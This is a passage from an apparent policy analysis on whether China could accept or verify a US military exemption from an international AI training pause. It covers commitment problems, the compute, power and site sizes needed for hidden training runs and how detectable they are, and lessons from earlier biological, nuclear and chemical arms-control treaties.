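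The pace of progress may change too. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models, and a return to that pace would cut every result in the first table by 60%. A secret team working without public research might also progress more slowly than the companies do now. But AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and in Gan's scenario this makes progress much faster near the end, with the second half of the capability scale taking about three months of an 18-month period.

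The formula also leaves out that the agreement weakens over time. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. Progress that would take the leading country 12 months at the start of the pause takes about seven months after a year and less than four after two years. A response that takes three months would then come almost too late. A treaty that also limited chip production could slow this. Gan's timings depend on the assumption that computing doubles every six months.

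The harm to China may also grow faster than the US lead. In the model, a 30% chance of falling 15 points further behind counts the same as a certain loss of 4.5 points, but a government might fear the gamble far more. If the harm grew with the square of the lead, for example, the gamble would be about one and a half times as bad as the certain loss.

Averages are even less useful if a large enough US lead would be decisive. In the case with likely detection and a quick response, the expected loss of 1.35 points combines a 24% chance of losing about 2 points with a 6% chance of losing 15. If a lead of 20 points let the United States disable China's defences, Beijing would care mainly about the 6% chance of the larger loss, and might find it too high even though the average loss was small.

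Patell and Guest doubt that AI will produce such an advantage. It would require the United States to be sure it could reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is very hard against a country with nuclear weapons. They add that foreign governments may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is technically unfounded. The shape of China's losses therefore depends on what China believes about AI as well as on what AI can do.

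### A promise that nobody could enforce

If both countries would gain more from a pause than they would lose, they should be able to find terms that suit both. Fearon (1995), an American political scientist, examined a similar puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, yet rational governments sometimes fight. He found two main reasons. Governments have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement later, which is known as a commitment problem.

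A pause would face both an information problem and a commitment problem. The US government would know whether it was training in secret, but China would learn almost nothing from a denial, because a cheating government would deny it as firmly as an honest one. Even if Washington were sincere when it signed, its sincerity could not bind the government that would hold a larger lead two years later.

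The United States might offer China more advanced chips to compensate for an exemption worth 15 points. If it promised to deliver them after the pause, China would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its word. If it delivered them at the start, China could use them to catch up, which would undermine the lead that many Americans regard as a condition for slowing down. A deal that would benefit both sides could therefore fail because neither could safely make its concession first.

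Patell and Guest describe two ways a shift in power weakens American promises. A penalty that seems large today, such as damage to the country's reputation, might seem small to a government with an overwhelming advantage. The government's intentions may also change, either because new people take office or because current officials are tempted by their new power. A two-year pause that began in mid-2027 would end under a new US president, so Beijing would have to judge the promises of someone it could not yet identify.

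Patell and Guest's argument also explains why an open exemption could be worse for China than a suspected secret programme of similar size. They think reassurance is hardest when a rival is certain that the United States will gain powerful new capabilities on its own. An exemption would remove much of the uncertainty, whereas China can still hope that a secret programme does not exist or will fail.

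Besides refusing to sign, China could respond with a pre-emptive attack or, less drastically, with sabotage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one country develops superhuman AI and argues that commitment problems in particular are likely to raise the risk of a pre-emptive war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. It warns that this would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly. A hidden programme inside a military site would be hard to see, and a government that thought it had found one might attack the wrong building.

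### How precautions could make the fear come true

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself lead to a response that leaves both sides worse off, even if neither government wants an advantage. The dilemma is most severe when other countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, as is the case with AI training. A model that finds software flaws can be used for defence or attack, and an inspector watching the training run could not tell which the government intended.

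If China signed the pause, put p at 0.3 and had no means of detection, it would expect to fall 4.5 points further behind. The PLA could start a hidden programme at 0.2 of the normal pace, which would gain 6 points in two years and more than cover the expected loss. Chinese planners would see this as a modest precaution.

If US intelligence found the programme, American officials would see a Chinese breach of the treaty, and those who had always said that China would cheat would feel vindicated. China's attempt to insure itself against an American programme could then cause one. If the United States responded with its own programme at half the normal pace, and extended the pause so that this programme also ran for two years, it would gain 15 points and its lead would end up 9 points larger than before. China would lose twice as much as it had feared, and both countries would lose much of the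 safety benefit.

A growing US lead could also tempt China to cheat. In Gan's main example, the two countries would have equal shares of control after a race, and each has reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If the leader could expect 55% of control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breach, and the agreement would hold for only about 11 months. At 60%, it would hold for less than three months. An exemption that doubled the American lead might encourage the Chinese programme that Washington feared.

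Better monitoring would reduce this danger but not remove it. Gan finds that the two countries could still race even when both can carry out enough inspections to make compliance worthwhile, because a government that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

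## Whether China could detect a hidden US training programme

China's chance of detecting a hidden US programme depends mainly on the programme's size. A large training run needs thousands of chips, plus a building, electricity and cooling that outsiders may notice, while a small run can fit in a few rooms.

### How many chips a run needs

At the 16-bit precision long used for training, an Nvidia H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 40% as an example of average use. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days:

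990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^21

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. The table's other assumptions are 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server, network and cooling power, and a price of $30,000 per chip.

| Size of the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 440 MW | $8.8 billion |
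| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 44 MW | $880 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4.4 MW | $88 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.44 MW | $9 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 0.04 MW | $0.9 million |

The actual chip count and power draw could be lower. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high at 8-bit precision, and some estimates put power use at only 1 kilowatt per chip. Under both assumptions, a 10^26 run would need about 15,000 chips and 15 MW.

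On the table's figures, a 10^26 run would use as much electricity as about 40,000 American homes. It would need a new or converted site, a power connection and deliveries of chips worth nearly a billion dollars. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* calls the monitoring of computing "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power sources are visible.

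A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would need about 37 standard eight-chip servers and less than half a megawatt. A large military base ordinarily uses far more electricity than that, so neither the building nor its power use would stand out.

A high limit is therefore easier to police, but it prohibits fewer training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several proposals. Two would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, one would ban those above 10^25, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. With a limit of 10^27, China would be looking for sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, but US agencies could lawfully do runs about 250 times the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1.

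### The cap of 16 chips

The draft treaty backs its low limit with the cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 16-bit precision and 40% average use, that many chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 8-bit precision they would take about two and a half years, or about two years at 50% use.

This cap makes verification simpler, because any undeclared cluster of more than 16 chips would break the treaty, whether or not inspectors could prove it had trained anything. Koopmanschap and Barten also examine two other proposals, one that would start regulating computing sites at about 100 H100s and another at about 1,000.

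Sixteen chips fill only two servers, and no satellite could tell a room with 16 chips from a room with 40. The 16-chip cap relies on a wide safety margin, since finishing a 10^24 FLOP training run in 100 days takes about 18 times as many chips as an owner may keep. It also relies on governments bringing almost every other chip into monitored sites when the treaty begins.

Even detailed plans for verification do not cover a run of 290 chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in such checks, though engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. But they limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly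 because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computer owners.

### Buildings, power and heat

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ask how small a site can get before each detection method fails. They think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden site. A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container whose air conditioning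 looks ordinary from outside.

The 10 MW figure is based on one public analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity use is a weaker clue because many other users also need a large, steady supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and the true number is probably higher. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW. Smelters and chip factories also run day and night. To search for a suspicious load, China would need records from American power companies, which it could get only through a treaty or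 by theft. Scher and Thiergart think that a site with 5,000 H100s, drawing about 6 MW, would probably be too small to find even with good data.

Thermal images can help show whether a known site is operating. SatVu, a British company that sells them, says its technology can record industrial activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. A warm roof shows that the computers inside are on, but it looks much the same whether they are training a model or answering questions.

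Satellites are the only method here that China could use without permission. Aircraft and drones capture more detail but need access to American airspace, and in February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run fall inside that range. China would probably notice a site of this size if the United States built it like any other data centre, but it could not count on noticing one that US agencies had worked hard to conceal. A secret run as large as those of the leading companies, which have gone well beyond 10^26 FLOP, would be much easier to detect.

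Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are used for. The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center is publicly known, and its reported power supply of 65 MW would be more than enough for a 10^26 run. There is no public evidence that the agency trains frontier models there, but only some form of inspection could reassure a suspicious Chinese analyst, because the same building and cooling plant could serve chips for storing intercepted messages or chips for AI. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because doing so could make verification much harder.

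The more hopeful studies mostly concern sites that monitors already know about. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install special hardware in the data centres, so it works only where both sides know that the data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit on training falls, while monitoring of known sites and new chips remains workable.

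### Following the chips

Small sites are hard to see, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and a search would lead inspectors to many irrelevant sites and into government networks that no state wants to open. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC does almost all of the most advanced manufacturing, three companies make the fast memory that the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

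If monitors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a hidden programme would have to use chips that already existed when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

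A million chips could carry out more than 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. Many of them probably belong to small companies, so the gap is not evidence of a secret programme, but it does mean that nobody could rule one out by counting chips from public sources. Even a complete list of owners would not rule out a secret American programme, since an agency could rent chips from a company on the list.

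Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their lives, from the factory to destruction, and regard this as one of the stronger methods. They concede that existing chips would be a challenge, although inspectors might be able to locate many of them afterwards. They treat satellite images, public records and information from data-centre suppliers only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. These weaker methods are still useful, because hiding a site from satellites may take more money and more contractors, who could reveal it.

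### People who might reveal a programme

Developing a frontier model takes a large team. Baker and colleagues counted the names credited in technical reports and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Their counts probably leave out many others who might know something, such as the builders and maintenance staff of the data centres.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them sooner than most other checks, but nobody knows how well they would work. An agency could use a small group of carefully vetted people, and interviewees could agree on a false story. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a project. For an American with a security clearance, telling Chinese officials about a classified programme would also be a serious crime unless the treaty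 and US law made an exception.

Staff movements could reveal a secret programme even if nobody talked. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. China could watch for well-known AI researchers who leave their companies and disappear from public life. These absences would be harder to notice today, since the leading companies already keep much of their research secret. But if a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, the sudden absence of 50 of them would be hard to explain.

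National intelligence services can do all of this without the other country's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that financial intelligence might reveal chip rentals or hiring. The paper also says that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence.

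Combining several methods should help, because a programme would have to escape all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that it is "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a training operation spread over many places. The institute also produced the draft treaty, so it has a stake in showing that the treaty would work. A government's own programme would also be harder to detect than a private group's, because the government would control the police and regulators who would otherwise look for it.

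Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of detection, and say that intelligence agencies' capabilities are hard to judge from public information. An 80% chance of detection would make a pause much easier for China to accept, but on their evidence that seems plausible only for the largest programmes. The chance of detecting a run of a few hundred chips on a secure base would depend almost entirely on spies and whistleblowers.

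### What each country can see

The two countries would not have equally good views of each other.

| What a monitor would look for | China watching the United States | The United States watching China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Company accounts and news reports, but no right to sales records | Records of American suppliers, but little on Chinese-made or smuggled chips |
| New data centres | Permits, lawsuits and local news for company sites, and mainly satellites for secret ones | Satellite images and official announcements, with little independent news |
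| Staff | Public careers of company researchers, then silence once they do classified work | Research papers and company news, under tighter state control |
| Spending | Detailed company accounts, but only totals for intelligence agencies | Some company accounts and procurement notices, but no breakdown of secret spending |

American openness makes it much easier for China to monitor companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks the construction, power and computing capacity of large AI sites using satellite images, public permits and other open sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, for one entry, analysts judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running because the site's turbines looked connected and Elon Musk had tweeted about it. Chinese intelligence could do the same work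 with more people and its own satellites.

This openness has gaps even for companies. Disclosure rules differ between states and towns, and Epoch AI estimated that its map covered about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide by November 2025. The map focuses on the largest sites, so that figure is a poor guide to what a thorough search could find. Public statements can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with satellite images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies.

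Classified work leaves much less of a public record. US intelligence agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year, and the government publishes little more than the totals. The chips for a 10^26 run would cost less than 1% of that $100 billion, and the chips for a 10^24 run would cost too little to change the rounded totals. Courts and journalists sometimes expose secret programmes, but often years later, and a pause might last only two years.

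Washington has a clear advantage over Beijing in tracking chips. It can order Nvidia and AMD to hand over their sales records, and its allies host most of the rest of the supply chain. Beijing has no such power over the companies that supply US agencies. Washington's advantage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips, but that does not change how well Beijing can track chips in the US.

Espionage could make up some of the difference. A study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found that the best American AI data centres are vulnerable to spying and to the theft of their models, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. During a pause, spying on them could reassure Beijing that the companies had stopped. The better protection against theft that Amodei wants would also reduce what China could check. Classified sites are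 presumably harder to penetrate, though not closed to China. US officials blamed Chinese hackers for the theft, discovered in 2015, of government personnel records that included security-clearance files on more than 20 million people. Those records, though old, might help Chinese intelligence identify people who do secret work.

### A target that shrinks

Monitors would also have to look for smaller training runs as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024, assuming a threefold gain from better algorithms each year, as the draft treaty also does.

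For the 10^26 run, this means that matching the result would take about 9,700 chips and 15 MW after one year, and about 3,200 chips and 5 MW after two. Satellites could reliably find the site needed when the pause began, but within 18 months the required site would fall below the 10 MW line. Newer chips would shrink it faster, since performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, but a treaty that tracked all new chips would keep them out of a hidden programme.

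A programme meant to advance the frontier would shrink less, because it would need chips for experiments as well as for its final run, and because a developer with more computing usually gets a better model from the same algorithms. By Gan's rule, keeping up half the normal pace would take a quarter of the research computing that American companies use, which would be difficult to hide. The runs that become easiest to conceal repeat what companies can already do, or post-train an existing model for a narrow task such as finding software flaws.

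The draft treaty's limits on efficiency research would slow the fall in the computing power needed for training, but they may be its hardest rules to verify, because such research needs relatively few chips. A classified US team that found a much better algorithm would not publish it, so Chinese monitors could keep searching for larger sites than the team needed.

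## What earlier arms treaties show about exemptions and hidden programmes

Negotiators of earlier arms treaties also had to decide what armed forces could keep doing and how rivals would detect violations. China stayed outside several of these treaties for years, and it has since taken public positions on all of them. Those positions are better evidence of how Beijing treats exemptions and inspections than anything it has said about AI training.

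### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but Washington and Moscow removed both, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

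At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, some of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. Several plants were ready to make thousands of tonnes of germ agents within a year of an order.

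Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They did not grasp its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times in little over a year to close the programme, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that his foreign and defence ministers discussed how to conceal it.

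The Soviet programme had by then broken the convention for more than 14 years. It had stayed secret despite its size, which is a reason to doubt that the staff of a hidden AI project would talk. But the Soviet Union was a closed society, and an American project would be harder to keep secret.

### Whether Moscow thought the Americans were cheating

There is good evidence that lower-ranking Soviet scientists thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a sham, but poor evidence that the people who decided to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention thought so. One popular account says this belief was why the Soviet Union cheated. If that account were true, it would be the best precedent for the fear that Chinese leaders might have about a US pause.

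Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB said that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union had to match it. The KGB claimed that the Americans were publicly closing their military laboratories while moving the work to universities and companies. A US agency could similarly use contractors to continue AI training during a pause. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

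The FBI and the US Army had added to the suspicion by using a double agent to mislead Soviet scientists. After November 1969, he falsely told them that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

The documents on the Soviet decision remain secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers would have known that the Americans really had stopped. He suggests that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably used the story of a hidden US effort to win over colleagues who thought germ weapons useless. Leitenberg found no mention of the American disinformation in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision. Two years earlier he and Zilinskas had been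 less sure, writing in their joint history that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

There is clearer evidence of other motives. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly said that the Party would pay for a weapon but not for ten medicines. Soviet generals wanted to match any new American technology. Suspicion of American cheating was useful to both, whether or not anyone at the top believed it. Chinese officials who wanted a secret AI programme could use suspicion of secret US training in the same way.

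Zilinskas also describes a 1970 article in a US Army journal about weapons that might one day target particular ethnic groups. Soviet officers, whose own journals seldom printed anything without official approval, would probably have taken it for policy. An American essay about winning the AI race could mislead readers in Beijing in the same way.

### American biodefence in 2001

The convention allows work on germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in types and quantities that those purposes justify. Like the defence clauses in AI law, it exempts work according to its purpose. In September 2001 the New York Times reported how far the United States had stretched this exemption.

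The newspaper described three projects. The Defense Department had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed bomblet. The Pentagon's intelligence agency also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax, because Russian scientists had reported making one and Moscow had not supplied a sample. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that officials said the Nevada plant had made only harmless substitutes and the bomblet had no fuse.

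In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said lawyers had found the work compliant and that secrecy kept hostile countries from learning about American defences. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation in the treaty negotiations, thought marginal violations rarely mattered unless a government had other reasons to raise them.

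Few governments protested, and the attacks of 11 September soon drew attention elsewhere. But one European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to call such work questionable if it had found it in another country. The same argument would arise if a US agency trained a dangerous model during a pause to learn how to defend against it, because the agency would own the model even if its intentions were sincere.

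A few weeks before the report, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. A reporter pointed out that under the protocol other countries could have demanded to see these projects. Clarke denied any connection, but one of her objections was that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense".

China still uses that rejection against Washington. Its disarmament ambassador said in 2021 that only the United States had obstructed a protocol for some 20 years, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021). In October 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called a verification mechanism "the most effective means to address compliance concerns". China's position has changed since the treaty was negotiated. It avoided those talks because it mistrusted both superpowers, and it joined the treaty only in 1984, according to NTI's *China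 Biological Overview*.

China risks little by supporting inspections while the United States blocks them, so its support does not show that the PLA would open its own laboratories. China also wants a say in the rules. In October 2026 it joined Russia and 16 other states in asking for a review of the UN procedure for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons, which relies on guidelines that date largely from 1990 (闫 2026, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*).

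### Reciprocal visits that never reached the military laboratories

After Pasechnik's defection, the two sides tried visiting each other. In January 1991 a British and American team saw four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts closed some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. Technical staff at one institute admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials contradicted them.

A Soviet team toured four American sites that December, found decaying bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers, and declared that the United States had a mothballed capability. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who was on the trip and later defected, recalled that the visit convinced him there was no American programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report that one existed.

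In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed, and in September Russia, the United States and Britain issued the Trilateral Statement. Russia said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. It agreed to visits to non-military sites at any time. Visits to military sites would follow "on a reciprocal basis", according to the State Department summary that FAS keeps online.

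A British minister later told the UK Parliament that officials had visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams then chose three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Resentment in the drug industry contributed to the US decision to reject the protocol in 2001.

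The visitors never entered the Russian defence ministry's laboratories. The talks ended in 1996, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military sites were still closed to outsiders. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik said about the past, but could not establish whether the military work had stopped.

Reciprocity would probably cause the same trouble for AI. A Chinese delegation would ask to see OpenAI or Anthropic, whose trade secrets are worth far more than Pfizer's were, while American visitors would care most about sites the PLA controls. Each government could open its companies and keep its military sites shut, but the remaining suspicion would then be about those sites.

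### Uranium for submarines

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons. Every other member must accept safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to track nuclear material. The treaty bans these members from having nuclear explosives but still allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as powering submarines with reactors.

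Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement covers this case. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, on several conditions:

- It must tell the agency and promise not to make explosives with the material.
- The two must agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
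- Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency may agree on timing and reporting arrangements, but it has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

No country used the clause in the half-century after the IAEA published it in 1972. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and its partners plan to deliver the reactors as sealed units.

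China has objected at the IAEA ever since. It argues that two nuclear powers would be handing tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, that inspectors could not reliably check what happened to it, and that paragraph 14 was not written with such transfers in mind. It wants all IAEA members to settle how the clause applies. The AUKUS governments reply that the clause exists for naval propulsion and that the details are for Australia and the agency to negotiate.

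The dispute is the nearest thing to a documented Chinese view of a military exemption inside a verified treaty. Beijing's concern is partly strategic, since the submarines could operate against its navy. China's own naval reactors are outside safeguards because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, and it objects to a rival coalition using the exemption. It would probably object at least as strongly to an exemption that let the Pentagon train models, even if the PLA had the same right on paper.

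Paragraph 14 is still more precise than the AI exemptions negotiated so far, because it makes a government declare the exempt material and its quantity. A pause could treat chips the same way and let each military withdraw a declared number from monitoring. But counting the chips when they returned would not show what they had computed, whereas measuring the uranium returned from a submarine can reveal a shortage, which would be evidence of cheating.

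### Nuclear tests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban could also cite a real method of cheating, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffled the shock. They assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret, and the scientific evidence was consistent with both positions.

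The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal because a ban on them would have needed inspections. Both countries moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after the treaty. A pause that banned only the training runs that satellites can find would encourage a similar shift to smaller runs and post-training.

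China denounced the 1963 test ban treaty as a fraud by powers that wanted to preserve their nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb 14 months later. At the time, China was behind and was being asked to accept a freeze that others had designed.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits every nuclear explosion. It had finished its last series of tests that July. During the negotiations it resisted letting countries use their own intelligence as grounds for an inspection, because American satellites and sensors were much better than Chinese ones. It also wanted inspections to be hard to approve, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve each one. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force, so no country can yet demand an inspection.

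The nuclear test ban allows laboratory work. American scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they simulate warheads on computers such as El Capitan. The United States had data from more than 1,000 tests to check its simulations against, while China had data from 45. An AI pause would protect the American lead in a similar way.

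Permitted nuclear experiments look much like prohibited ones from outside, so suspicion persists. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site, and in February 2026 it accused China of a secret test. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the accusation in Geneva on 23 February as an invented excuse for the United States to resume its own tests, according to Sing Tao Headline's *美指华秘密核试并扩充核武库 中国裁军大使斥毫无事实依据* (2026). Four months earlier, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing on an equal basis with other countries.

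Chinese officials also say that the United States abandons arms treaties when they no longer suit it. Global Times' *China will not accept US' hypocritical approach* (2026) reports a Chinese statement that lists US withdrawals from the treaties on missile defence, medium-range missiles and observation flights, and the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that China's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, criticised an American obsession with "absolute strategic advantages" at the UN in October and said that the consensus against nuclear tests could not be challenged. China has its own reasons to make this case, since it refuses to join the talks on limiting nuclear forces that Washington wants it to join. But the withdrawals did happen, and Beijing would take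 them into account when judging the exit clause of a pause.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection rules of the four cases. It permits defensive work, such as testing gas masks against nerve agents, but a country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes. The country must also declare the few facilities that make these chemicals and open them to inspectors. A pause could include a similar capped military exemption by letting armed forces train models using up to a declared amount of FLOP.

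The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, including a military base, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point because either the United States or China could block a visit.

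The host may protect its secrets through managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also keep inspectors out of the area the other side named for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Removing every trace of nerve agent from a plant in that time is difficult, but an operator could delete a training run's files and logs in minutes.

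No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits, including to the military depots where the United States and Russia stored their declared weapons. In September 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Six months later somebody poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England, with a Russian-developed nerve agent. Britain blamed Moscow, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the inspectors to identify the chemical but did not demand to see a Russian laboratory.

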